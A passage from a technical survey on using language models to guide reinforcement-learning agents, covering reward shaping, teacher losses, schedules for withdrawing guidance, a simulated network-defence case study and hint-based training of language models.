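| Drop the key again | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 | 0 |

Without any extra reward, going straight for the box returns 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. With potential-based shaping it returns

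0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.81

The total is the same because the start has zero potential, but the learner now gets a signal at the first move. If it picks up the key and drops it again, it receives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0, so it gains nothing by repeating those two moves.

With the plain bonus, going straight for the box returns 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Picking up and dropping the key forever returns

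0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5/0.19 ≈ 2.63

The best policy is now to stay in the first room and repeatedly pick up and drop the key. A smaller bonus would prevent this only if it were below 0.19, or below 0.02 with γ = 0.99. Giving the bonus only once per episode also prevents it, but the reward then depends on whether the learner has already collected the bonus, which the learner may be unable to observe. A one-off bonus can still encourage a pointless detour if the guide names a useless subgoal.

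The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break in code. The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, including episodes that end in failure. Otherwise the learner keeps part of the bonus for ending in a promising state. The potential must also depend on the state alone. If the language model revises the potential during training, the value subtracted for each state must still equal the value added for it, so a replay buffer should store the states and recompute the extra reward.

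A wrong potential slows learning. If the guide wrongly rates a useless ball as important, the learner will pick it up early on and must learn from experience that this leads nowhere. In table-based Q-learning, shaping has exactly the same effect as changing the starting estimate. Substituting Q = Q_shaped + Φ into the update cancels the extra reward and leaves ordinary Q-learning that starts from Q = Φ. This is close to how Kadkol and Wong initialised their learner.

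The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly a neural network will find the best policy, or whether it will find it at all. *MIRA* compares its method with LLM-RS, which turns a language model's plans into potential-based rewards. On a key-and-door task with distracting objects, LLM-RS improved faster than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return.

### Copying the guide for a while

The guide can also act on the policy directly, through the loss. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced a method called LLM4Teach, which minimises

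L = L_RL + λ E[KL(π_T ‖ π)]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, π_T is the guide's distribution over actions, and λ is a weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

KL(π_T ‖ π) = Σ_a π_T(a|s) log[π_T(a|s)/π(a|s)]

It is zero when the learner's action probabilities match the guide's, and it is large when the learner gives low probability to an action that has high probability under the guide.

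Language models are poor at choosing motor commands, so the guide in LLM4Teach chooses among ready-made skills, such as exploring, going to an object or picking it up. Engineers train these skills beforehand. If Pr(k|s) is the probability that the language model picks skill k after reading a description of the state, and π_k is that skill's own policy, then

π_T(a|s) = Σ_k Pr(k|s) π_k(a|s)

The team estimates Pr(k|s) by asking the language model the same question several times, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. On a task with two exit doors, the learner trained faster with these probabilities than with a single definite answer. Both methods worked about equally well.

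When a guide overrides an on-policy learner's actions, the learner learns least where it most needs help. The teacher loss avoids this problem because it pushes each action's logit (its score in the network) by λ(π_T − π), where π_T and π are the guide's and the learner's probabilities of taking that action. The push is therefore strongest where the two differ most. If the guide picks up the key with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.01, the push on that action's logit is 0.89λ.

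The weight λ starts high, falls linearly to a small constant, stays there for a while, and then drops to zero. Training then continues on the environment's reward alone. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* later applied the same loss to network defence.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLM4Teach on four key-and-door tasks. Plain PPO struggled even on the easiest. A hierarchical learner with the same ready-made skills but no language model is a fairer comparison. It eventually solved all four tasks but needed over 10,000 training iterations, and LLM4Teach learned much faster. In one task, only the key that matches the door's colour works, and the language model sometimes recommended the wrong key. The language model averaged a return of 0.52 when acting alone, while the learner it had taught reached 0.77. The learner's network has about 24,000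 parameters, and the language model has 130 billion.

The learner's improvement over its language-model teacher depends on the environment's reward, which penalises the teacher's mistakes. Some mistakes were fatal, such as walking into lava, while others only wasted time, such as exploring after the key and the door were both in view. The teacher also proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a second key while holding the first. On the easiest task, which Zhou and colleagues had used to train the skills, the language model alone succeeded nearly every time, so the learner had little room to improve on it.

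### If the weight never reaches zero

A permanent penalty for disagreeing with the guide changes the policy that training converges to. The size of the change depends on which way round the designer writes the divergence. LLM4Teach uses KL(guide ‖ learner). Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, use KL(learner ‖ guide), with a weight α. They treat the language model as a prior, meaning an initial belief about which actions are sensible, and show that the best policy under this penalty is

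π(a|s) ∝ p_LLM(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The learner multiplies each action's probability under p_LLM, the language model's distribution over actions, by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

Suppose the learner must choose between a blue key worth 0.8 and a red key worth 0, and the guide prefers the red one. For a single decision with known values and a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability that the final policy takes the wrong key is:

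| Penalty | Guide gives red 90% | Guide gives red 100% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(guide ‖ learner) | 11% | 12.5% |
| KL(learner ‖ guide) | 0.3% | 100% |

With KL(guide ‖ learner), the learner has to keep some probability on whatever the guide recommends. If the guide puts all its probability on one action, the learner keeps λ/Δ on that action, where Δ is how much worse the recommended action is. Here that is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. With KL(learner ‖ guide), experience almost entirely corrects a mild error. But if the guide gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite, so the learner can never choose it. The weight also matters a great deal, since raising α from 0.1 to 1 makes the learner with the 90% guide take the red key about 80% of the time.

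Zero probabilities easily arise by accident. Yan and colleagues estimate the guide's distribution from five sampled suggestions, and an action with a true probability of 10% is missing from all five about 59% of the time. Five suggestions worked better than one in their tests.

Only one of their three algorithms, GFlan-Prior, limits the guide to training. It uses PPO to train a separate policy, itself a small language model with under a billion parameters, and needs the larger guide only for the penalty. It clearly outperformed the same policy trained without the penalty, though it was sensitive to α. The other two algorithms have the guide propose a few actions and a learned Q-function choose among them, so they still need a language model at runtime, though it can be smaller than the one used in training. A 4-billion-parameter model never solved a set of household tasks by itself, but with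 a Q-function trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 35% of them and only 8% of unseen tasks.

Liu, Huang and Wu (2026), in *LaGO*, keep the penalty on for the whole of training. Their guide never writes any text. It works in two stages:

1. The team adds small networks to Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that translate numerical states and actions into the model's internal representation. Another small network turns its output into an action. The team trains these parts to predict the next action in expert demonstrations.
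2. They freeze this guide and train a separate policy of about 57,000 parameters with PPO. The loss has an added term β × L_prior, where L_prior penalises the policy for giving low probability to the guide's action. In continuous tasks it compares the two distributions, which has the same effect as KL(guide ‖ learner).

LaGO raised the average success rate from 15.1% to 27.2% on a task of rearranging balls, and from 2.7% to 15.2% on a set of robot-arm tasks. It helped most on tasks that the demonstrations covered. On unseen ball tasks, success rose only from 13.8% to 14.8% in the easier group, but from 0.7% to 14.0% in the harder group.

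It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the language model, because LaGO's guide learned from expert demonstrations and the PPO baseline had none. A small network trained on the same demonstrations might also have worked as a guide, and would have been a useful comparison. The only relevant test replaced Llama 2 with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Performance dropped, sometimes below plain PPO, so the choice of language model matters, and a weak guide with a constant weight can hurt performance.

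On the robot-arm tasks, the guide did better than both plain PPO and the policies it taught. LaGO's advantage there is that its policy is about 100,000 times smaller than the guide. Liu and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee, and they leave reducing β during training to future work. By the calculation above, a constant β would preserve some of the guide's errors even with unlimited training.

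### A memory that adjusts the advantage

MIRA changes the advantage A, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state, and leaves the reward and the loss formula unchanged. In a sparse task, nearly every early advantage is close to zero, so PPO has almost nothing to learn from. MIRA adjusts the advantages using suggestions from a language model, and it stores those suggestions so that it rarely has to query the model again.

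The store is a memory graph. Some nodes are subgoals, such as opening the door. Others are short stretches of behaviour that lead to a subgoal, each with an estimated reward and a confidence score. Before training, the language model supplies the first subgoals and stretches. During training, the learner's better attempts replace them, and MIRA deletes most entries that go unused for 100 episodes. If the graph gives no useful signal for several episodes in a row, MIRA prompts the language model with a batch of recent observations to get a new plan. It keeps the plan only if the model's word probabilities are high enough or, where these are unavailable, if at least two of three sampled answers agree.

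For each step the learner takes, MIRA computes a utility

U = confidence × estimated reward × goal match × similarity

Similarity is 1 if the learner's position, direction and action all match the stored step, 0.7 if only position and action match, and lower or zero otherwise. Suppose a stored step has confidence 0.8 and estimated reward 0.5, the subgoals are the same, and the learner faces a different way. Then U = 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.28. PPO then uses the adjusted advantage

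Ã = ηA + ξU

With η = 1 and ξ = 0.25, a weight MIRA uses on Door Key, this step's advantage rises by 0.07. This increase is small, but early in training it may be the only signal.

Putting the bonus in the advantage prevents the key-juggling problem. When a bonus is part of the reward, the value estimates propagate it to earlier steps, so dropping the key becomes valuable because it allows another pickup. MIRA's utility never enters the value estimates, so it makes picking up the key more likely without giving the learner a reason to drop it.

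*MIRA* proves that the adjusted update approaches the ordinary PPO update if η tends to 1 and ξ tends to 0. This follows almost directly from the condition, since a term with zero weight has no effect. The theorem does not show that the learner reaches the best policy, or the policy that plain PPO would have reached. The paper plots the falling weight for FrozenLake, a simple grid task. For four other tasks, it lists only positive weights in its settings, such as 0.25 and 0.15 for Door Key, so it is unclear whether those runs met the condition.

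A shorter companion paper, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, uses Ã = A + ξU and gives no schedule for ξ. It argues that the utility naturally becomes negligible as the advantages become more reliable. But the advantages of a policy's usual actions shrink towards zero as the policy improves, so a utility with a constant weight could gain influence. On a task with a 300-step limit and Farama's reward formula, a wasted step lowers the reward by only 0.9/300 = 0.003, which a lasting bonus of 0.07 could easily outweigh. The theory in *MIRA* scales the utility by the average size of the advantages, which limits the problem, but the utility term still doesn't vanish unless ξ does.

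MIRA also lets the language model name actions to discourage, and the software lowers those actions' scores in the policy until the current part of the task is complete. The convergence theorem covers only the advantage, so an engineer who removes the guide has to check separately that these penalties are gone.

On Door Key, plain PPO ended training with a return of 0.009. MIRA reached 0.295 with only the suggestions gathered before training, 0.902 with ten further queries during training and 0.91 with twenty. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from advice given during training. On unseen layouts, MIRA succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 97% for LLM4Teach and 90% for a hierarchical learner. The paper also describes MIRA's success rate on this task as about twice the hierarchical learner's, which can only refer to performance during training.

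MIRA's main advantage over LLM4Teach is that it makes fewer language-model queries. On the key-and-door task with distractors, MIRA used about 30 queries per run and LLM4Teach more than 500, with similar final returns. Statistical tests on the other tasks found no significant difference between the two methods, but the published figures imply that the tests compared only three runs of each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in return on Door Key runs from −0.18 to 0.21, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

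MIRA can recover from some bad advice. Gemma 3's advice was to check the door after every pickup, and the learner performed poorly. With Claude Sonnet 4, the learner plateaued for a long time but eventually recovered as its own attempts improved the memory. In another test, a less suitable model replaced the original late in training, and the check on its answers was turned off. Learning remained stable but slowed, and the final return was slightly lower.

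### What a wrong or lasting term leaves behind

The channels differ most in what happens when the guide is wrong and its influence never ends:

| Extra term | Effect of a wrong guide at constant weight |
|---|---|
| Bonus or shift in the reward | Can make the wrong behaviour optimal, because small bonuses add up over many steps |
| Potential-based reward | Slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged |
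| Penalty KL(guide ‖ learner) | Keeps some probability on the guide's wrong actions |
| Penalty KL(learner ‖ guide) | Nearly removes mild errors but permanently excludes actions with zero probability |
| Utility in the advantage | Favours wrong actions whose cost is smaller than the bonus |

Only potential-based shaping is safe to leave on, so it is the best choice when the guide can rate states and the designer cannot be sure of removing the guide's influence on time. However, it gives the guide less control, because it can favor one action over another only through the states they lead to. A teacher loss can favor actions directly and strongly influences the agent from the first update, but its weight has to reach exactly zero, as does the weight of a utility term in the advantage.

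Setting the weight to zero removes the term from future updates but does not undo past ones. With LMGT, the replay buffer still holds the shifted rewards, so the learner keeps learning from them until new records replace them. The engineer can avoid this by storing r and δ separately. The value network's estimates will also reflect the old shifts until further training corrects them. An on-policy method has no replay buffer, but a learner that has copied the guide too closely may almost never try the alternatives. In the example with two keys, a learner that takes the blue key once in 10,000 attempts has little chance to discover that it is better, even though the loss no longer discourages taking it.

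## Withdrawing the guidance: a worked case in network defence

If the guidance ends too early, the agent goes back to exploring blindly, but if it continues too long, the agent may stop improving because it copies the guidance too closely. Designers have used four kinds of withdrawal: a hard stop, a timed decay, a decay tied to the agent's performance, and an end point set by an advisor model.

### Choosing a schedule

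A hard stop keeps the guide at full strength until a preset episode and then switches it off. It is simple to build and check because the learner acts alone after that episode. But the learner has to adjust all at once, often in states that the guide used to handle.

A timed decay lowers the guide's weight bit by bit. A linear decay over N updates, for example, sets the weight at update t to

λ_t = max(1 − t/N, 0)

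The learner's weaknesses then show up while the guide can still correct some of them. N is hard to choose because it must be set before anyone knows how fast the learner will improve. The decay should also end well before training does. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), where a language model learned from a teacher model, reducing the teacher's weight to zero by step 200 led to a higher final reward than reaching zero only at the last step. A constant weight led to an early plateau. Even a small leftover weight can hurt. *RELAY* (2026) compares several continuations of the same language-model training run. Reducing the teacher's weight was briefly better than removing the teacher, but removal gave clearly better scores later.

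Tying the decay to performance avoids having to guess N. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the guide plays the first h steps of each episode and the learner plays the rest. In the box task, the guide would at first fetch the key and open the door, so the learner would only have to find the box. Each time the pair reached a target success rate, h would shrink and the learner would take over a little earlier, until it played the whole episode.

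Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, use a smoother rule. They set the weight of a teacher loss to

λ_t = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0)

where M_S is the learner's average success rate over its last five updates and M_T is the teacher's own success rate. A learner that succeeds half as often as its teacher gets a weight of 0.5, and once it catches up, the teacher goes for good. The learners here were language models with 7 billion parameters, working on household, shopping and science tasks in text. The teacher was a smaller model that the team had already trained on each task. They compared this rule with timed schedules over 150 updates:

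| Schedule for the teacher's weight | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hard stop after update 80 | 57.2% |
| Cosine-shaped decay over 80 updates | 62.2% |
| Linear decay over 80 updates | 63.5% |
| Linear decay over 60 updates | 63.3% |
| Linear decay over 40 updates | 59.6% |
| Linear decay over 20 updates | 68.3% |
| Linear decay ending when the performance-tied one did | 63.9% |
| Tied to performance | 69.7% |

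The performance-tied rule performed best, but a linear decay over 20 updates nearly matched it. Oddly, a decay over 40 updates did worse than one over 20 or 60, and chance is the most likely reason. Each figure comes from three evaluations of a single trained policy, so the results don't show how much training runs vary. The main benefit of the performance-tied rule may be that the designer doesn't have to try several values of N.

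Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence that guidance should end at some point. With the same pair of models, a learner with a constant teacher weight averaged 39% over five tests, while a learner with no teacher averaged 53%. They also trained learners at several skill levels for 15 more steps, with and without the teacher. The teacher helped less as the learner approached its level, and did harm once the learner was ahead. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical language model, applies the same principle to individual examples. Its training keeps a teacher's answer only if that answer scores higher than the learner's best attempt at the same question.

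Some guides have no success rate to compare with the learner's. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, therefore watch only the learner's reward. They trained small PPO policies for a robot arm with suggestions from a large model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They query the large model less often as the reward improves, and switch it off permanently once recent rewards have risen steadily and their measure of improvement exceeds 3. They chose 3 because the measure stayed around 2 for learners that were still stuck, so a task with a different reward scale would need a different threshold. They warn that the rule may be brittle where outcomes are very random, presumably because a lucky streak could end the guidance too soon. Their learners succeeded 78% of the time on average,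 against 34% for plain PPO trained for the same number of steps, but they did not compare the trigger with a timed decay.

An advisor model, as in GuidedSAC, can detect behaviour that a score doesn't capture, such as an odd gait, and can restore the guidance if the learner gets worse. But Ma, Pu and colleagues limited their advisor to preset periods and tested the timing of guidance without it, so their results don't show that an advisor times guidance better than a fixed schedule does.

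### The simulated network

Konur Tholl and colleagues at the Royal Military College of Canada and Polytechnique Montréal have tried several of these schedules in CybORG, a simulator in which an attacker spreads through a company network and a learner defends it. The main network has 13 hosts (computers), and the most important is the operational server. At each step the learner picks a host and either analyses it, removes a malicious process from it, restores it to a clean state, patches it, isolates it from the network or reconnects it.

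*Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the total reward in the standard version of this task is never positive, and that zero means a perfect defence. Tholl's team modified the simulator by adding patching and isolation, removing the decoy services that a defender could set up, and changing the reward (*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, 2025). Their scores of roughly 25 to 70 are therefore not comparable with other CybORG results.

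### Four techniques with an ordinary teacher

Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, began with a reinforcement-learning agent as the teacher instead of a language model. The teacher had only 100 episodes of training, which left the learners room to outperform it. The learners used PPO and updated their networks every eight episodes. Each technique had 10 runs of 500 episodes.

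| Technique | Withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for following the teacher | Hard stop at episode 40, or 10% less per update | No noticeable benefit |
| Masking all but the recommended action | Hard stop after 32 episodes, or 25% less per update | High reward at once, then a drop |
| Masking all but the recommended host | Hard stop after 48 episodes, or 10% less per update | Lower reward at first, smaller drop |
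| Teacher loss | Hard stop after 24 episodes, or 25% less per update | Teacher's level by about episode 20 |

They also tried giving the learner the recommendation as an extra input, in three different encodings, and none of them helped.

Reward dropped when the mask was removed because PPO learns little from forced actions, which left the agent with a weak policy. Even when the mask was withdrawn gradually, reward fell from about 50 to about 40. The teacher loss changes the policy itself, and both stopping it abruptly and decaying it gradually worked, so a designer can end a teacher loss more abruptly than a mask. The unguided learner needed about 110 episodes to reach the teacher's level and caught up with the guided learners by about episode 180.

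### A language model as the guide

The second study, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, combines techniques, testing the combinations first with a reinforcement-learning teacher, which takes much less compute to run than a language model. Masking with the teacher loss gave a high early reward and a smooth transition when the forced guidance ended. Masking with the recommendation as an input started equally well, but the learner fell below the unguided baseline once the forced guidance ended. It had apparently never learned to connect the input with the matching action. While the mask determined its actions, the learner gained little from using the input or developing a good policy of its own. A language model's mistakes can't explain this failure, because the test didn't use a language model.

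The team then replaced the teacher with Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and extra training on cybersecurity text. It scored highest of four candidates on 100 questions about which action to take, but its score was only 45.5 out of 100. It was also biased towards hosts with "enterprise" in their names, which it prioritised over the operational server, and towards hosts that came early in the prompt. The team replaced the names with neutral labels, listed the hosts in order of importance and stated how many hops each was from the operational server.

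Guidance had full strength for 32 episodes. The team then reduced it by 25 percentage points every eight episodes, so it reached zero at episode 64. The same schedule controlled both channels. The mask multiplied the probability of every action except the recommended one by a factor that rose from 0 to 1. The loss for the policy was

L = σ L_PPO + (1 − σ) L_teacher, with L_teacher = −log π(a_T|s)

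plus a term that encouraged randomness. Here a_T is the recommended action, and σ also rose from 0 to 1. While σ was zero, the environment's reward had no direct effect on the policy, so the learner began with pure imitation.

In the best version, the guided learner started at an average reward of about 55, compared with about 25 for the unguided one, over 10 runs. The 55 mostly measures the guide, since the mask made the learner follow it. The reward of about 68 after guidance ended is a better measure of the learner. The unguided learner caught up at around episode 4,800, and the team describes the guided learner as converging about 4,500 episodes sooner. Final performance was comparable, so the guidance shortened training but did not produce a better defender.

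The language model took about 3.7 seconds per new response on a fast data-centre GPU. If the episodes had 32 steps, as in the team's later work, 64 episodes would need about 2,050 responses, which would take roughly two hours to generate.

The first version with the language model did worse because it gave the learner a single recommended action at each step. This learner's reward was about 59 after the guidance ended, and its results varied much more between runs, especially from episode 5,200 to 6,600. To find out why, the team compared how three agents spread their probability:

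| Agent | Top action | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 episodes of single-action guidance | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 100 episodes of ordinary PPO | 21.64% | 8.53% | 5.52% |
| 10,000 episodes of ordinary PPO | 54.86% | 21.91% | 8.86% |

The loss −log π(a_T|s) is lowest when the recommended action has a probability of 1, so it trains the learner towards always choosing that action, even if the guide was uncertain. Guidance lasted 80 episodes in this comparison but only 64 in the main runs, so the learners in the main runs may have had less extreme policies.

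The remedy was to use the language model's whole distribution. The team multiplied the model's probability for each action word by its probability for each host label. If "isolate" has a probability of 0.6 and host 4 has 0.5, isolating host 4 gets 0.3. The learner then minimised its policy's divergence from this distribution, much as in LLM4Teach, so the guidance stops changing the policy once the two match. Multiplying the probabilities crudely treats the choice of action and the choice of host as independent, but it takes far fewer queries than querying the model about every possible action separately.

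### Why an over-confident policy is hard to correct

The softmax function turns a policy network's logits z_i into action probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that only two actions matter. The learner isolates the wrong host with probability 0.9996 and takes a better action with probability p = 0.0004. If the better action earns D more reward, an average step of plain policy-gradient learning raises its logit by

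η p(1 − p) D

where η is the learning rate. For p = 0.0004, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0004. For comparison, the PPO agent with 10,000 episodes splits its probability between its top two actions at about 71 to 29, and with p = 0.29 the factor is about 0.2. The over-confident learner therefore moves about 500 times more slowly. Adding up the steps until both actions are equally likely, it needs about 640 times as many updates.

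These are average steps, and most batches contain no useful information. The learner tries the better action about once in 2,500 visits. A batch of eight 32-step episodes has 256 decisions. Even if all of them concerned this one choice, the better action would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once.

PPO rescales its updates, so these ratios won't hold exactly, but the basic problem is well known. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a similar bound for outcomes instead of single actions. As the probability p of one outcome approaches 1, the policy gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) found that standard methods need many updates to escape such a state, and named bad initialisation as one cause. They propose a different gradient estimator that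 uses errors in the value estimates and noise in the reward to escape.

The network-defence team offers a different explanation for the unstable results, suggesting that small changes to the top action's logit can greatly shift an over-confident policy. But lowering that logit by 1 reduces the action's probability only from 99.96% to 99.89% in the over-confident policy, compared with a drop from 54.86% to about 31% in the less confident one. An over-confident policy is therefore more likely to be stuck than unstable. Results could still vary widely between runs if some learners escaped and others did not, but the variance peaked about 5,000 episodes after the guidance ended, so its link to over-confidence remains uncertain.

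### Copying the guide and then stopping

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same language model with an improved prompt that sets out a fixed sequence of reasoning steps. The new prompt raised the model's own average reward by about 35%, to roughly 70. A learner with 64,910 parameters then trained for 240 episodes, after which its training stopped. Its updates relied only on imitating the model's choices and did not use the reward.

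The small copy did about as well as the language model and better than both an unguided PPO learner and one that went on to learn from the reward. Tholl and colleagues trained the unguided learner for 50,000 episodes, with 10 runs. After episode 23,000, its average reward sometimes exceeded the copy's but never stayed above it. The copy's results were steady, as expected of a policy that has stopped learning. Some individual PPO runs beat the copy. An engineer deploys a single policy, so picking the best PPO run might give a better defender if testing can reliably identify it.

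The team also built nine networks with 4 to 12 hosts and repeated the distillation on each, keeping the same prompt structure but allowing more time for larger networks. With 7 hosts, the unguided learner overtook the copy at around episode 700. With 5, 6, 8 and 9 hosts, it drew level by about episode 1,250. The team reports no catching up with 4, 10, 11 or 12 hosts. On every network, the copies varied less between runs than the unguided learner did. These results show that the method works on networks of different sizes, but not that a single trained policy would, because each network had its own copy.

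Tholl and colleagues then tried to improve on the language model by fading out its guidance and letting the learner continue training on the reward. The reward declined each time, so they tried seven changes. Several concerned the critic, whose predictions PPO uses to compute its advantages.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the critic more strongly on the guide's actions | Fell to the unguided learner's level by about episode 2,000 |
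| Start with a critic from 10,000 episodes of ordinary PPO | Same |
| Double the critic's training passes during the transition | Same |
| Adjust the learning rates of policy and critic | Slower decline |
| Multiply the guide's weight by 0.99 per update | Slower decline |
| Stop training the critic at the transition | Sharp drop between episodes 350 and 500 |
| Use the guide's whole distribution | Lower at first and better after the transition, but still below the language model |

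Multiplying the guide's weight by 0.99 at each update would not fully withdraw the guidance on this timescale. With an update every eight episodes, the guide would still have about 8% of its original weight after 2,000 episodes.

The ready-trained critic may have failed because it had learned to predict the returns of an ordinary PPO policy, not those of a policy that imitates the language model. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with off-policy learners on robot tasks. The pretrained value estimates fitted the starting policy rather than the one that further training was moving towards, so they gave little or no benefit. However, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that pretraining the critic helped PPO in some environments, though not in the humanoid-robot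 ones.

Tholl and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause is policy misalignment. A network can have several good defences, and the one that earns the most reward may not be the language model's. The learner would then have to unlearn the first defence while acquiring the second. This could explain a temporary dip in reward, but it explains a lasting decline less well. If the language model's defence earns 70 and the learner's later defence earns less, the learner has moved away from the better-rewarded defence. Noisy updates could instead be pushing the learner from a good policy towards a worse one where it gets stuck. The slower decline with lower learning rates fits both explanations, and none of the seven changes distinguishes between them.

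The quality of the guide probably explains why the second study had more success with continued learning. The language model scored only about 52 with the older prompt, and PPO could improve on that. With the new prompt it scored 70, which PPO rarely sustained even after tens of thousands of episodes. Before choosing a schedule, an engineer should measure the guide's score and compare it with what an unguided learner eventually reaches. Fading the guide out and continuing to train makes sense if the guide is worse, but if it is better, the safer plan is to train the agent to imitate it, save that version, and accept further training only if the result scores higher.

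### Warning signs at withdrawal

Over-confidence is easiest to fix before the guidance ends. If the learner gives more than 99% of its probability to one action in states where several are reasonable, the engineer should soften the guidance or increase the bonus for randomness before withdrawing the guidance. A fall in randomness after withdrawal is not a problem in itself. In *RELAY*, randomness fell well below its level under continued guidance while scores kept improving. High confidence is more worrying if the score is flat or falling.

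A weak learner can also earn a high reward while a mask is guiding it. If guidance is removed once the reward from guided episodes is high enough, a good guide can trigger the removal before the learner has learned anything. The trigger should use episodes in which the learner acts alone, or the learner should take over only a few steps at a time, as in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*.

A dip in performance after the guidance ends can be harmless. In the robot-arm experiments by Moroncelli and colleagues, the return fell for a while after the switch-off, but the success rate held steady or improved, so both are worth logging. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) distinguishes "unlearning", a drop from which the learner may recover, from "forgetting", which damages the starting policy so badly that recovery is nearly impossible. The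 two can look the same early on, so the engineer should save the policy and critic before withdrawal and decide in advance how long to wait for a recovery. A fall below the performance of an unguided learner with the same amount of training is more serious, because the learner would then have done better without the guidance.

If the critic's predictions move away from the actual returns at the same time, the policy is probably changing faster than the critic can follow. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) traces early drops to this mismatch. Training the critic more often only reduced the drop. Penalizing moves away from the starting policy removed it, but could limit how good the policy eventually became.

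Problems can also appear late. The single-action learners in the second network-defence study were most erratic more than 5,000 episodes after their guidance ended, so a test that stopped at episode 500 would have missed the problem. An engineer who trains only one learner would also miss it, because it showed up as a wide spread across 10 runs.

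## Checking whether the learner depends on its hints

A guide can also add hints to the learner's observations. The learner still picks every action and receives only the environment's reward, so it can learn when to follow the hints. But removing the guide changes the policy's input, and a policy that has learned to copy its next action from the hint may perform poorly without it.

### Hints with an availability flag

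*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* tries this design on small PPO agents. Each agent's input includes a hint field and a flag that equals 1 when a hint is available. Every five or ten steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reads a text map of the grid, the agent's last five actions and its task, and suggests an action. On all other steps, the hint field holds a neutral value and the flag is 0.

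The agents trained on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written missions. Their final success rates were:

| Task | No hints | Hint every 10 steps | Hint every 5 steps | Perfect hint every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the only object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up the object at a described location | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

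On the easiest task, perfect hints from a planning program cut the training needed for 50% success from 1.08 million frames to 120,000. The language model's hints matched the best action in 73% of a sample of 30.

The paper reports no test with the hints switched off, so the 29.5% is the result for the learner and the guide working together. Hints every five steps led to better results than hints every ten, but the learner may have learned more from the extra hints or may just have been getting more help when the researchers measured it.

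Another reason to doubt that the 29.5% would hold without the language model is that, in the main runs, the language model received the text of the mission but the policy apparently did not. Hints could therefore include which object to fetch, and the policy would lose that information when the hints were removed. When the policy also received the mission text, success on the hardest task was 20.4% with hints and 15.9% without. That 4.5-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the hints add, though it still includes the benefit of having them at test time.

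The flag does give the policy some practice at acting alone, since four out of five steps have no hint. But during training, the next hint is never more than five steps away and can correct a wrong turn, which can't happen after deployment.

### Language models that train with hints

The evidence is much better for learners that are themselves language models, because researchers routinely train them with hints and test them without hints. The learner answers a question, often in mathematics, and typically receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The hint is extra text in the prompt.

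Many of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the learner gets nothing from the question. With G answers and a success probability of p, the chance of a mixed group is

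1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each of eight answers has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, the chance that they include both correct and incorrect answers is 7.7%. A hint that raises p to 0.5 raises that chance to 99.2%. The box task has the same problem, with a lucky first success in place of the hint.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLL, a method that trains a second language model to write the hints. When all eight of the learner's answers to a question fail, the hint-writer reads the question, one failed answer and a reference solution, then proposes four hints. The learner attempts the question eight times with each valid hint, then trains on the most useful group of attempts. POPE, an earlier method that the paper cites, uses the opening of a reference solution as the hint.

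In both methods, the update directly makes a correct answer more likely given the question and the hint together. At test time the learner gets only the question, so any improvement there has to come through generalisation.

### Hint reliance and its bound

HiLL's measure of dependence compares how likely the same answer is with and without the hint. For an answer τ to question q with hint h, the hint reliance is

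ρ(τ) = log π(τ|q+h) − log π(τ|q)

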